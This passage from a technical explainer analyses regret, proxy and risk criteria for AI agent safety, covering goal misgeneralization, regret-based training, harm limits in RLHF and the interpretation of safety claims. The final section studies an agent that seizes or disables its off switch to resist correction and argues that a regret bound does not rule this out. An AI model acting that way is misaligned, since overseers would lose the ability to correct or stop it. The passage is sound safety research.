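| Tune | 30 | 10 | 100 | 1 |
| Leave alone | 60 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Minimax regret picks "Tune" on the original scale, "Leave alone" if we multiply the second goal by ten, and "Overhaul" if we divide it by ten, even though rescaling changes only the goal's units.

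Dividing each regret by the best achievable value doesn't solve this. Under goal 1, Tune falls 30% short of the best, but adding 900 to every value reduces the shortfall to 3%. Turner instead divides by the difference between the best and worst achievable values. This gives the normalized regret described earlier, which Turner calls *proportional regret*. Multiplying a goal's values by a positive number or adding a constant to them doesn't change it. In the example, Tune's largest proportional regret is 0.5 on all three scales, and every other policy's is 1.

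If a goal and its opposite are both possible and the agent can't learn which is correct, every policy has a proportional regret of at least 0.5 under one of them. Reversing a goal turns its best policy into its worst, so a policy with a proportional regret of 0.2 under a goal has 0.8 under the opposite goal. Turner shows that the possible goals include such a pair whenever the correct goal could assign the states any values within some range.

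Real designers are rarely that uncertain. The utility company may be unsure how to weigh cost against reliability, but it knows it doesn't want a blackout. If every goal on its list ranks a blackout last, the list may contain no opposites. Even the two goals in the table aren't exact opposites. An agent that picks Overhaul one time in five and Tune otherwise has a proportional regret of only 0.4 under each goal.

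Proportional regret ignores scale, so it treats a goal under which the policies barely differ as being as important as one under which millions of lives depend on the choice. Designers who know that one goal matters more than another should use that knowledge, but to do so they need a common scale.

The result also changes if people can correct the agent later. Suppose they give it the right goal after t steps, and that until then it could always get back to its starting point within k steps. With each step counting γ times as much as the one before, the worst-case proportional regret is at most

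$$1-\gamma^{\,t+k}$$

If people correct the agent after 10 steps and it can return in 5, the bound is about 14% when γ is 0.99 and about 1.5% when γ is 0.999. The bound assumes that people can give the agent any policy they like and that it doesn't resist, assumptions Turner calls optimistic. If the agent has to make an irreversible choice early, the correction may come too late.

### Low average error

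Developers often train a model to predict how people would rate an agent's behavior, then check the model's average error. Marklund and colleagues report that *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions* (Fluri, Lang and colleagues, 2025) measures performance by normalized regret. The paper's result, stated in its subtitle, is that low training error does not guarantee low regret.

Suppose, for example, that the grid agent chooses among 10,000 maintenance plans, the best of which is worth 100. The learned model scores 9,999 of them correctly but gives 101 to the remaining one, which causes a blackout and is worth 0. The model's average error is only about 0.01 points, but the agent picks the blackout plan every time, for a regret of 100.

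A limit on the largest error is much more useful than a limit on the average error. If no score is wrong by more than ε, the plan with the highest score is at most 2ε worse than the best plan, because the scores can underrate the best plan by up to ε and overrate the chosen one by up to ε. *Best-of-N through the Smoothing Lens* (2025) finds a similar result for a common method in which a language model writes N answers and a learned reward model picks the one it scores highest: the upper bound on regret grows with the reward model's largest error. Actual regret may be lower than this bound, but a low average error isn't enough for the guarantee.

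The largest error is hard to limit. Everitt and colleagues considered assuming that the observed reward is always within ε of the true one, but rejected that assumption because it fails in all their examples. In one of them, a robot in the shower observes the maximum reward when the true reward is close to zero.

### Goals that are right about almost every state

*Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* studies how strict a test must be to exclude every catastrophic goal. The designers measure the share of states on which the agent's goal and people's goal disagree, and the agent passes if this share is at most β. The railway agent described earlier is wrong about only one of the four switch settings, the one that leads to the crash, so it passes if β is 25% or more.

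The general theorem is that if people rate no state as perfect, any test that permits even one error admits a catastrophic goal. One such goal matches people's values exactly, except that it gives the worst state a value of 1. In the railway example, people's favorite setting is worth only 0.9, so this goal ranks the crash first. With 20 switches there are about a million settings, so the permitted error rate has to be below one in a million to exclude such a goal, and then only a perfect copy of people's values passes.

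The test can allow more errors if some states are perfect. If people gave 1 instead of 0.9 to letting both trains go straight, an agent that also gave 1 to the crash would be indifferent between the two. Cross and colleagues call a goal catastrophic only if it leads to the worst result however the agent pursues it, so the agent would also have to underrate the perfect setting, which makes two errors out of four. In general, if people's values include at least three different levels and m states are perfect, a catastrophic goal needs at least m + 1 errors. The indifferent agent could still crash the trains, so a test that excludes only catastrophic goals may still allow dangerous ones.

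A similar result holds for worlds that vary continuously. Here the test ignores differences between the agent's goal and people's values that are smaller than some tolerance, and requires larger ones to be rare. However strictly these two limits are set, some goal passes the test and is still catastrophic. Roughly, the construction adds a spike to people's values at the worst point, too thin for sampling to find reliably.

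Real goals may not have such thin spikes, but this helps much less when the world has many dimensions. Suppose the world has one dimension of length 1, and a goal needs a distance of at least 0.1 to change from 0 to 1. The agent and the people must then disagree by more than 0.1 on at least 4.5% of states, so a test that allows such disagreement on only 4% would detect the problem. In ten dimensions, the region where they disagree this much can be less than one ten-trillionth of the world.

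A third version assumes that the agent wants more of everything people want and only makes the trade-offs differently. A restaurant agent, for example, might care about both customer satisfaction and the number of meals served. It would always reach a result where neither could be improved without reducing the other. But with some trade-offs, it would choose the result of this kind that people like least, which might be a huge number of terrible meals.

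In this version, the worst proxy can do much worse than an ordinary mistake. Suppose the possible combinations of meals and satisfaction form a quarter circle, and the owners care twice as much about satisfaction as about meals. An agent that swaps the two weights still achieves 80% of the best possible value, but one with the worst possible weights achieves only 45%.

### Two meanings of η-catastrophic

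Cross and colleagues use the term "η-catastrophic" differently from Marklund and colleagues. Cross and colleagues call a goal η-catastrophic if the true value ends up at or below the level η as the agent gets better at pursuing the goal, so a smaller η is worse. In Marklund and colleagues' usage, η is the share of the distance from baseline value to orthogonal value that the agent has lost, so a larger η is worse.

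On a scale from 0 to 1 with a baseline of 0.4 and an orthogonal value of 0, a 0.9-catastrophic goal under the first definition can lead to a value as high as 0.9, more than twice the baseline. Under the second, 0.9-catastrophic performance is at most 0.04. Marklund and colleagues also point out that the first definition has no reference values, so calling a goal η-catastrophic doesn't by itself show that the agent made things worse.

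### How much information a safe proxy needs

The railway theorem is about the worst goal that a test lets through. Marklund and colleagues prove something about every proxy in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*. In their model, the designers fix the proxy before the agent learns what it can bring about. The agent then learns this perfectly and picks the policy with the highest average proxy score. If its average true value is at least s, the proxy must contain at least this many bits of information about the designers' preferences:

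$$\frac{1}{a}\left[s\log_2\frac{s}{u}+(1-s)\log_2\frac{1-s}{1-u}\right]$$

Here, s is the safety threshold. The uninformed level, u, is half a standard deviation above the best average true value that an equally capable agent could achieve if its goal had nothing to do with people's preferences. Attainability, a, is the chance that a capable agent, if it tried, could bring about whichever particular outcome is easiest.

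If s is 0.5, u is 0.01 and a is one in a million, the part in brackets is about 2.33, so a safe proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

A simplified case shows where the number comes from. Suppose 1% of outcomes are safe, and the outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will be attainable. The agent will pick the outcome in that group that the proxy ranks highest. Since the designers don't know which group it will be, they need a proxy that ranks a safe outcome first in about half of the groups. A random proxy would do this in 1% of them. Getting from 1% to 50% takes at least 2.33 bits of information per group.

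But 2.3 million bits is only about 290 kilobytes, smaller than many photographs. The bound becomes prohibitive only if attainability is much lower, such as one in a trillion, which raises it to about 290 gigabytes. Marklund and colleagues argue that the real requirement is far greater, because an outcome for a coding agent is a complete record of future requests, data and logs. Specifying one outcome might take terabytes, and a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of them.

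The formula gives a figure in terabytes only if u is extremely small. Reducing u from 0.01 to one in a million raises the part in brackets only from 2.33 to about 9. For it to reach a terabyte, u would have to be around 2 to the power of minus 16 trillion. Whether u is anywhere near that small depends on what a very capable agent with an unrelated goal would do to the world. Marklund and colleagues later abandoned a reference value of this kind for that reason.

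The theorem's most questionable assumption is that the values of different outcomes are independent. An agent that learns that a blackout on Monday is bad would learn nothing about whether a blackout on Tuesday is bad. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second version, in which outcomes fall into known groups. Outcomes in the same group have the same value, and the values of different groups are independent. The formula is the same, except that a is now the chance that the agent can reach some outcome in the group.

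They argue that a would still be tiny, because similar outcomes are about equally attainable. In the extreme case they consider, either every outcome in a group is attainable or none is. Suppose instead that a group has a million outcomes, each with an independent one in a million chance of being attainable. The agent can then reach at least one about 63% of the time, and the bound falls from 2.3 million bits to less than 4. This is only a lower bound, so four bits may not be enough, but it no longer gives any reason to think that a safe proxy is out of reach.

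The theorem also doesn't apply to an agent that keeps learning what people want. Marklund and colleagues suggest that the designers give feedback as they watch the agent, and that the agent ask about outcomes it is unsure of. The designers then don't have to prepare for every outcome that might be attainable.

### Limiting how hard the agent optimizes

Another response is to keep the proxy and optimize it less. In Marklund and colleagues' model, the agent starts by picking at random among the best policies anyone could choose without information. It then multiplies each policy's probability by $e^{\lambda \times \text{score}}$, where the score is the policy's average proxy reward, and rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. A small λ keeps the agent close to its starting probabilities, much as developers keep a language model close to its original version during later training.

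In an invented example, an agent has a million policies, all equally likely at first. One is a disaster worth 0, but the proxy scores it 1. Another 1% are worth 0.9 and the rest are worth 0.5, and the proxy scores all of these correctly.

| λ | Average true value | Chance of disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.0001% |
| 20 | 0.89 | 0.07% |
| 100 | 0.28 | 69% |
| 200 | 0.00002 | over 99.99% |

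At first, optimization mostly moves the agent from mediocre policies to good ones. Later it moves the agent from good policies to the disaster.

Marklund and colleagues prove that for any number of bits above zero, however small, there is some proxy with that much information and some λ that beat the starting point, provided the best uninformed policies aren't always equally good. They call this "Goldilocks' Law".

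This result is much weaker than it may sound, because it doesn't show whether a proxy the designers already have would help, by how much, or how to find the right λ. In the railway example, any amount of optimization does harm. If the agent starts with all four settings equally likely, the average value to people is 0.5. It falls to 0.49 at a λ of 1 and to 0.26 at a λ of 10, because the crash is a quarter of the options from the start. Someone who doesn't know about the error can't tell from the proxy scores which of the two situations they are in. Quantilizers have a similar weakness, since their guarantee depends on how rare the dangerous actions are at the start.

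### Some proxy or a typical one

The railway theorem proves that a catastrophic proxy exists, and Goldilocks' Law proves that a useful one exists, but neither shows what training is likely to produce. Cross and colleagues admit that the spiked goal in their continuous version isn't very natural, and they expect most natural proxies that pass a strict test to be well aligned.

The information bound comes closer to describing a typical proxy, because it covers every proxy with too little information. But it applies to average performance under a particular prior, so if people's real preferences are more regular than that prior allows, a short description of them may be enough.

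For a rough idea of what ordinary errors might do, suppose there are a million states and the best is worth 0.9 to people. Training produces a goal that scores all but 100 of them correctly. Those 100 are picked at random, and their scores are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1. Each has a 10% chance of scoring above 0.9, so the chance that at least one does is about 99.997%. An agent that optimizes perfectly will then almost certainly choose a state that its goal overrates, even though the error rate is only 0.01%.

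But that state is very unlikely to be the worst one. It is effectively a random state, so its value will be that of a typical state. If most states are nearly as good as the best, the designer loses little, but in the Minecraft example the designer loses the whole city.

The calculation depends heavily on the errors being random. If every score were within 0.05 of the correct one, the agent would lose at most 0.1, however many were wrong. But people mostly rate ordinary situations, so the largest errors may be in unusual ones, and an agent that searches widely enough will find them. Designers therefore need to know how large the errors are in all the states the agent could reach, including those nobody has tested.

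## Training an agent toward a criterion and measuring the result

An agent can learn the wrong goal even when every reward it receives is correct. Abdel Sadek and colleagues illustrate this with a mouse that searches a maze for cheese. In training, the cheese is nearly always in the top-left corner, so a mouse that learns to go to that corner collects almost as much reward as one that learns to go to the cheese. If the cheese is somewhere else, the mouse that learned to go to the corner still runs there skillfully. Researchers call this *goal misgeneralization*. The agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but pursues a goal that only happened to match the intended one in training.

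### Two theorems about rare situations

In most training mazes the cheese is in the corner, so a mouse that seeks the cheese behaves the same as one that seeks the corner. Only a maze with the cheese elsewhere can distinguish them. Training also never finds the exact optimum, so Abdel Sadek and colleagues ask which policies come within a small margin ε of it.

Suppose scores range from 0 to 1 and a share α of the training mazes are revealing. After training, this share rises to β. In each revealing maze, a policy can score perfectly on the wrong goal and still score more than C below the best possible score on the right goal.

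The first theorem is about expected value. If α is no larger than ε, some policy comes within ε of the best average in training, but afterward pursues the wrong goal perfectly and falls more than βC short of the best average. Pursuing the wrong goal loses nothing in ordinary mazes and at most 1 point in revealing mazes, so the average loss in training is at most α. If α and ε are both 1%, β is 90% and C is 0.5, the policy loses at most 0.01 in training and more than 0.45 afterward.

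The second theorem is about minimax regret. If a policy's largest regret across the mazes is within ε of the smallest achievable, its average score is within ε of the best in every mix of those mazes. The mouse sees the whole maze, so one policy can do the best thing in each, and the smallest achievable largest regret is zero. A policy within ε of that has a regret of at most ε in every maze, and therefore on average over any mix. The converse also holds, so a designer who wants an average score within ε of the best in every mix has to find such a policy.

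The first theorem shows that the wrong goal is possible, but not that training will produce it. The second follows almost directly from its premise, because an agent within ε of the smallest worst-case regret already does well in every maze, however rare. Whether training can produce such an agent remains to be seen.

The designers must be able to train the agent in the mazes that would reveal a wrong goal, and the reward there must be correct, but they don't need to know in advance which mazes those are or what the wrong goal might be. Requiring a correct reward is a strong assumption, because errors in a reward are most likely in unusual situations. If the designers mistakenly rewarded the mouse for reaching the corner in the rare mazes, minimizing regret would teach it to go to the corner. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that real rewards may be wrong in such cases.

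### Searching for high-regret situations

The training method comes from Dennis and colleagues, who called the general approach *unsupervised environment design*. In their version, one program builds mazes and two agents try to solve them. The designers want to train the first agent, and they use the second to estimate the best achievable score. The maze-building program's reward is the second agent's best score minus the first agent's average score, which estimates the first agent's regret.

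The program earns nothing from an impossible maze, because both agents score zero. The agents also get more reward for reaching the goal quickly, so the program earns most from the easiest maze that the second agent can solve and the first can't. The first agent therefore gets harder mazes as it improves. Dennis and colleagues' proof treats the program and the second agent as a team. It shows that if training reaches a point where neither the team nor the first agent can gain by changing strategy, the first agent has the smallest possible worst-case regret. However, nothing guarantees that training will reach such a point.

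In tests on two difficult mazes designed by people, agents trained on high-regret mazes solved 40% of trials in the first and 18% in the second. Agents trained against a program that simply tries to lower the agent's score solved 10% in the first and none in the second. Agents trained on random mazes solved none in either.

The methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested don't need a second agent. The simpler one samples mazes, stores up to 4,096 with the highest estimated regret, and trains the agent only on stored mazes. The more advanced one, ACCEL, also makes small random changes to stored mazes and keeps the new versions if their regret is high.

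Both methods need the best achievable score in each maze to calculate regret. The researchers tried computing it exactly with an algorithm, which is feasible in a small maze but not in most real tasks. They also tried estimating it as the highest score the agent had achieved so far in that maze.

### Results in three maze tasks

Abdel Sadek and colleagues trained agents on three tasks, varying the share of revealing mazes from 0.001% to 10%, and then tested the agents on revealing mazes. Agents given ordinary training, which samples from a fixed mix, learned the right goal only when revealing mazes were fairly common.

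| Task | Usual training maze | Revealing maze | Share ordinary training needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the cheese | Cheese in the corner | Cheese elsewhere | About 10% |
| Find the cheese | Cheese on a dish | Cheese and dish apart | About 1% |
| Open chests with keys | 3 keys, 10 chests | 10 keys, 3 chests | About 10% |

In the third task, an agent with the wrong goal keeps collecting keys after it has enough to open every chest. With fewer revealing mazes in training, the agents still did well in ordinary mazes, and in revealing mazes they scored highly when measured by the wrong goal. They had learned to navigate, so a lack of ability didn't cause their failure.

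Agents trained using ACCEL with exact best scores learned the right goal in all three tasks at every nonzero share of revealing mazes tested, even one in 100,000. The other regret-based methods usually beat ordinary training but failed when revealing mazes were too rare. Even successful agents sometimes did badly in particular cases, such as a few cheese positions.

ACCEL with estimated scores had the worst result, performing below ordinary training in the keys-and-chests task. An agent seldom gets a high score by luck in a maze with only three chests, so its highest score there can be far below the best possible one. The estimated regret is then too low, and the method stores other mazes instead. Regret can rarely be calculated exactly outside toy problems, so the result with estimated scores may be the more realistic one.

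Longer training helped only a little. In the dish task, ordinary training gradually overcame the problem when 0.1% of mazes were revealing. When the share was lower, 1.5 billion steps of ordinary training helped less than 200 million steps of most regret-based methods.

The search must also be able to reach revealing mazes. In the main experiments, ACCEL's changes could move a wall or the mouse but couldn't turn an ordinary maze into a revealing one. When the researchers allowed changes that could do this, ACCEL prevented the problem even if the original mix contained no revealing mazes. A designer doesn't need to know which situations are dangerous, but the program that generates situations must be able to produce the dangerous ones.

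The percentages in the table are not general thresholds, because how much evidence an agent needs depends on how much easier the wrong goal is to learn than the right one. In the dish task, the agent's input encoded the dish's position six times and the cheese's position once, which made the dish easier to learn. When Abdel Sadek and colleagues encoded each position once, even ordinary training became fairly robust with few revealing mazes.

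### Why training on the worst case failed

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also trained agents toward the maximin rule by storing the mazes in which the agent scored lowest. These agents did badly even in ordinary mazes. In the corner task, about 80% of the stored mazes were unsolvable for most training mixes, compared with about 18% of the ordinary mazes that the method sampled from. The researchers think training failed mainly because an agent that never gets a reward, as in an unsolvable maze, has nothing to learn from.

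Maximin itself is also too weak here, because a single impossible maze makes it rank every policy equally, as the solar storm did. Ties can also occur without an impossible world. Suppose the grid agent could see whether the new design was faulty. It could then install the design if it was sound, for 100 points, and leave the system alone if it was faulty, for 40. Always leaving the system alone has the same lowest value, 40, so maximin ranks the two policies equally. Minimax regret accepts only the first, which has no regret in either world.

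### When the agent can't see which world it is in

In the original grid example, the agent can't see whether the design is faulty, so the best it can do is limit its largest regret to 20 points by mixing Overhaul and Tune.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues extend their second theorem to such agents, but the guarantee is weaker. If R is regret and P gives the share of each world after training, the agent's average value falls short of the best achievable by at most

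$$\varepsilon+\min_\pi\max_w R(\pi,w)-\min_\pi\sum_w P(w)\,R(\pi,w)$$

In the grid example, the second term is 20. The third is 0.4, the average regret of Overhaul when 1% of designs are faulty. Even with ε at zero, the agent's average may therefore be 19.6 points below Overhaul's. The mixture of Overhaul and Tune has exactly this shortfall, averaging 79.4 compared with Overhaul's 99. Minimax regret protects the mouse in rare mazes without lowering its average, but the grid agent gives up some average value for the same kind of protection.

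Unavoidable regret can also stop an agent from learning other things. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, describe an agent that trains on two kinds of maze. In a T-shaped maze, it must turn left or right without knowing where the goal is, and it gets 1 point for the right choice and −1 for the wrong one. Guessing averages 0, so its regret is 1 however long it trains. In an ordinary maze it can earn at most 0.9, so its regret never exceeds 0.9. A program that always picks the mazes with the highest regret will pick only T-shaped ones, from which the agent has nothing more to learn. The agent may never learn to solve ordinary mazes, but it still satisfies minimax regret because its largest regret is as small as possible.

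Beukman and colleagues show this with a game in which one of 64 levers is correct. The agent can see which one in some rounds but not in others. The correct lever earns 1 point and any other loses 1, but both amounts are ten times larger when the answer is hidden. Guessing in those rounds gives a regret of about 19.7 points, while regret in the other rounds never exceeds 2. Regret-based training therefore used almost only rounds with a hidden answer, and the resulting agent picked levers more or less at random even when it could see which was correct.

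A proposed refinement works in stages. The first stage minimizes the largest regret as usual. The next keeps the agent's behavior fixed in every situation that can arise in the highest-regret worlds and minimizes the largest regret in the remaining worlds. This repeats until no worlds are left. The overall worst-case regret stays as low as before, and the agent can improve wherever it can tell that it isn't in one of the highest-regret worlds. In the lever game, the new method picked the correct lever every time the agent could see it.

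Beukman and colleagues designed these tasks to show the problem, and they note that it has rarely been serious in earlier benchmarks. One reason is that a single policy can often do well in every world. Another is that current regret estimates are imprecise, so the search is less likely to keep choosing worlds where the agent can't improve. More accurate estimates would have helped in the keys-and-chests task, but they could make this problem worse.

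Minimax regret has the same problem when a designer uses it only as a test. The grid agent's largest regret can't fall below 20 points, so the test would also pass an agent that loses 15 points on a routine repair it could have done perfectly.

### Limits on harm in language models

Developers often fine-tune a language model (train an existing model further) by rewarding responses that a second, learned model scores highly. Some also train a *cost model* to score how harmful each response is, and set a limit on these scores. Their results depend on what the limit applies to.

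Suppose a model gives 1,000 responses. Of these, 980 are harmless and have a cost of −1 each, while 20 are seriously harmful and have a cost of 20 each.

| Criterion | Result | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Average cost of at most 0 | −0.58 | Passes |
| 90% confidence that the average cost is at most 0 | Upper bound of −0.46 | Passes |
| At most 5% of responses with a cost above 0 | 2% | Passes |
| Average cost of the worst 5% at most 0 | 7.4 | Fails |

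The harmless responses offset the harmful ones in the average, and being more confident about the average doesn't change this. The model would pass a 5% limit on the share of harmful responses but fail a 1% limit.

**Confidence in the average.** Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, start from Safe RLHF, a 2023 method that maximizes average helpfulness while keeping average cost at or below zero. Safe RLHF doesn't guarantee that the finished model meets the limit. Their method trains the model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then tests it on prompts that they set aside beforehand. If m responses have an average cost of $\bar c$ and a standard deviation of s, the model passes when

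$$\bar c+t\,\frac{s}{\sqrt m}\le 0$$

where t depends on the required confidence and is about 1.28 for 90% and a large sample. If the model fails, the method returns no model at all. Under standard statistical assumptions, and if users' prompts resemble the test prompts, the chance of returning a model whose true average cost exceeds the limit is at most 10%.

In 30 trials with a small model, the new method never returned a model that exceeded the limit. If the true failure rate were 10% and the trials were independent, the chance of seeing no failures would be only about 4%. But every model passed the final test, so the trials don't show how well that test catches bad ones. In a separate comparison with five limits, Safe RLHF exceeded the two strictest and the new method met all five, though the researchers ran each only once.

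GPT-4 also compared the two methods' responses to 100 prompts. It judged the new method's response less harmful in 46% of cases and more harmful in 29%, with ties in the rest. It also judged the new method more helpful, by 55% to 30%. Both methods used the same reward and cost models, so the comparison is fairly direct. Still, a stricter limit can't by itself raise the highest achievable helpfulness, so the gain in helpfulness probably comes from some other difference in how training went.

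The meaning of a zero cost is less certain. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on people's judgments of which of two responses was more harmful. If 5 were added to every cost, the model would fit these judgments equally well, so they don't determine where zero lies. Safe RLHF also trains the cost model to put harmful responses above zero and harmless ones below it, but Chittepu and colleagues left that step out. Their guarantee therefore limits a cost whose zero point may not separate harmful responses from harmless ones.

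*Certifiable Safe RLHF* (Banerjee, 2025) uses a classifier that labels each response safe or unsafe without comparing it to another. It also uses a fixed penalty, whereas such methods usually adjust the penalty during training. Human evaluators preferred the resulting model to existing ones in about 60% of comparisons, for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Because the method changes both the classifier and the penalty, this figure doesn't show which change helped.

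Fine-tuning a model for a new task can undo its earlier safety training. Entesari and Fazlyab (2026), in *Beyond Average Safety*, try to prevent this with 5,000 prompts that each have a safe response. For each prompt, they measure how much the model's log-probability of the safe response drops. They want at most 5% of these drops to exceed 0.1, which makes the safe response about 10% less likely.

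Training works by small adjustments, and these usually don't change a count of how many cases are over a line. Entesari and Fazlyab therefore replace the count with a quantity that is never smaller and that changes gradually. With their settings, each case contributes

$$\max\big(0,\;1+10(\Delta-0.1)\big)=\max(0,\;10\Delta)$$

and the average contribution must be at most 0.05. In other words, the average drop must be at most 0.005, counting improvements as zero. This does enforce the 5% limit, because if more than 5% of cases dropped by more than 0.1, the average would be above 0.005. But what the model actually trains on is a strict limit on an average in which gains can't offset losses. Kosoy's Hippocratic formula has the same form.

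In the hardest test, half of the 1,000 fine-tuning examples were harmful and the rest were school mathematics problems. The table shows the results for the model Qwen-3.5-4B, including those for two of the seven rival methods.

| | Harmful responses | Mathematics accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Before fine-tuning on the task | 35% | 17% |
| No protection | 64% | 63% |
| SafeGrad | 50% | 54% |
| AsFT | 35% | 14% |
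| Entesari and Fazlyab | 36% | 27% |

The method kept the rate of harmful responses almost unchanged while the model learned some mathematics, but the model learned much less than it would have without protection. On an easier task, judging whether film reviews were positive, the protected model gave harmful responses 34% of the time and was 96% accurate, compared with 55% and 97% without protection. The main comparison doesn't include the same algorithm with an ordinary average limit, so the results don't show how much the new criterion contributed.

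The limit is also relative to the model's state just before fine-tuning on the task. Another model, Llama-3.1-8B, originally gave harmful responses to 55% of the test prompts. After the researchers' preliminary safety training, this rose to 79%. Their method then kept the rate between 78% and 79%, which meets a criterion of not getting worse, but few users would find that rate acceptable.

**The worst share of responses.** *Risk-Averse Finetuning of Large Language Models* (2025) describes training on conditional value at risk, the average over the worst share of results. The developer has to choose that share before training. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models*, train a single model whose users can choose it afterward. During training, the method picks a share α at random for each prompt and samples several responses. It also learns a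 threshold h, and adjusts both the threshold and the model to raise

$$h-\frac{1}{\alpha}\,\text{average of }\max(0,\;h-\text{score})$$

With the best threshold h, this equals the average outcome in the worst share α of cases. For Overhaul in the grid example, with α at 5% and h at 100, it gives 100 − (0.01 × 100)/0.05 = 80, the same figure as before.

Liu and colleagues report that their adjustable model did about as well as models trained separately for each share. Building the setting into the model's parameters controlled its caution more reliably than describing the desired caution in the prompt.

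This objective takes the worst responses to each prompt separately and then averages over prompts. So if one prompt in 1,000 leads to responses that score 100 points lower than they should, the objective falls by only 0.1. A developer worried about rare prompts as well as rare responses would have to take the worst share of all prompt-response pairs together.

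## Judging what a safety claim establishes

Developers who have trained an agent under one of these limits may then claim that it is safe. A reader can look for five things to work out what such a claim establishes. One example is the claim that Overhaul has an average regret of only 0.4 points.

1. The benchmark. Here it is the best policy for each world, so the figure doesn't compare the agent with having no agent.
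2. The worlds and their probabilities. There are two, a sound design (99%) and a faulty one (1%). A cyberattack isn't on the list.
3. The time span. The agent acts once, so the figure doesn't cover a second overhaul.
4. The cut-off. Whether 0.4 points is small depends on how many points a catastrophe loses.
5. The assumptions. The values in the table must match the designers' true preferences, and the 1% must be about right.

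The reader can then ask which other criteria the claim implies the agent meets. For example, someone who reads a bound on regret usually wants to know the chance of a disaster.

### From regret to the chance of a catastrophe

Suppose that an agent's expected regret is at most ε, that no outcome is better than the benchmark, and that every catastrophe falls short of the benchmark by at least K points. If a catastrophe has probability p, catastrophes alone add at least pK to the expected regret. No other outcome can subtract anything, because none beats the benchmark. So pK can't exceed ε, and

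$$p\le\frac{\varepsilon}{K}$$

This is Markov's inequality. In the grid example, the only catastrophe is a faulty overhaul. It is worth 0 when the best policy would have scored 40, so K is 40. The table also includes the policy that gives up 1 point to test the design and installs it only if it is sound.

| Policy | Expected regret | Highest risk this allows | Actual risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overhaul | 0.4 | 1% | 1% |
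| Test first | 1 | 2.5% | 0 |
| Tune | 29.8 | 74.5% | 0 |
| Leave alone | 59.4 | No limit | 0 |

The policy with the lowest regret in the table is the only one that risks catastrophe. Low regret limits that risk, but high regret may come entirely from missed improvements, as it does for Leave alone. A reader therefore can't tell which of two agents is safer by comparing their regret. Converting regret into a limit on risk is also not much use for proving that a risk is tiny. To show this way that the risk is at most 0.1%, the designers would need an expected regret of at most 0.04. No policy in the table comes close, although three of the four have no risk.

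For an agent that acts repeatedly, K depends on when the catastrophe happens. Suppose an agent can earn 1 point a day for 10,000 days, a catastrophe ends all earnings, and someone proves that total expected regret is at most 100 points. A catastrophe in the first half of the run loses at least 5,000 points, so its probability is at most 2%. But a catastrophe on the last day loses only 1 point, so the agent could cause one every time without exceeding the 100-point limit. The designers can extend the 2% limit to the whole run by counting every catastrophe as a loss of at least 5,000 points, but they then have to prove the 100-point limit again with the new scoring.

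### When the benchmark policy is dangerous

The condition that no outcome beats the benchmark is easy to overlook. Suppose the designers know that the new design is sound, but installing it has a 1% chance of setting off a random failure that destroys the grid. An overhaul still yields 100 points 99% of the time and 0 otherwise, but this is now chance within a single world. Overhaul is the best policy in that world, so its value of 99 is the benchmark and its regret is zero. A successful overhaul scores 100, which beats the benchmark and breaks the condition. Dividing zero by K would suggest no risk, but the risk is still 1%.

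The conversion fails because the benchmark of 99 is an average, and a successful overhaul beats it by 1 point. If no outcome beats the benchmark by more than G points, these gains can cancel at most (1 − p)G of the loss from catastrophes, and the limit becomes

$$p\le\frac{\varepsilon+G}{K+G}$$

With ε = 0, G = 1 and K = 99, this gives the correct 1%.

The same correction is needed when the benchmark is having no agent. Overhaul beats that benchmark by 59 points on average, so its expected regret is −59, but it still has a 1% chance of destroying the grid. Kosoy's Hippocratic formula avoids the problem by ignoring gains. Overhaul's average shortfall under it is 0.4, and dividing by 40 gives 1% again.

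### Which guarantees imply which

| If this is true | Does this follow? | Answer | Reason or counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret is at most ε in every world | Average regret is at most ε under any prior | Yes | An average can't exceed the largest entry |
| Average regret is low | Regret is low in every world | No | Overhaul averages 0.4 but has a regret of 40 if the design is faulty |
| Average regret is low | Catastrophe is unlikely | Only with the conditions above | Random installation failure: no regret, 1% risk |
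| Catastrophe is impossible | Regret is low | No | Leave alone averages 59.4 |
| Value is above the catastrophe line in every world | Catastrophe is unlikely | No | Choosing Overhaul one time in three and otherwise Tune averages 20 if the design is faulty |
| Average value reaches a set level | Catastrophe is unlikely | No | Overhaul passes any level up to 99 |
| Average regret per step goes to zero | Failures eventually stop | No | An agent that causes blackouts on √T of its first T days |
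| The agent is never worse than no agent | Catastrophe is unlikely | No | A grid that would have collapsed anyway |
| Each action has a risk of at most 1% | Total risk is at most 1% | No | 100 independent actions can have a total risk of 63% |
| Regret in the chance of avoiding catastrophe is subconstant, compared with a mentor | Catastrophe is unlikely | Only if the mentor is safe | A mentor who destroys half the grids |

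Some of the failed conversions still give a weak limit. If average regret is at most ε, then regret in a world with probability P can't exceed ε/P. For the faulty design, this limit is 0.4/0.01 = 40, which equals its actual regret. In a one-in-a-million world, the same average would allow a regret of 400,000, so an average guarantee gives the least protection in the rarest worlds.

A satisfactory average also limits the risk of catastrophe if outcomes have a maximum value, but the limit is low only when the average is close to that maximum. If the maximum is 100 and a catastrophe is worth less than 10, an average of at least 60 means the chance of a catastrophe is at most 40/90, or 44%. An average of 99 lowers this limit to about 1.1%.

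### Would a regret bound rule out an agent that resists correction?

An agent is *corrigible* if it lets people correct it or switch it off. In *My take on Vanessa Kosoy’s take on AGI safety*, Byrnes reconstructs how Kosoy's approach could make an agent corrigible without a separate proof. The argument is that an agent that seized control of its off switch would do badly on its objective, and a proved regret bound rules out doing badly, so the agent will leave the switch alone.

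A bound on expected regret limits the chance of a harmful action only if the objective assigns that action a large enough loss. For example, if seizing the off switch always loses at least 0.5 points and expected regret is at most 0.01, the chance that the agent seizes it is at most 2%. But an agent that disables its off switch and then does its job perfectly loses nothing on an objective that scores only the job, so a regret bound on that objective doesn't rule out this behavior.

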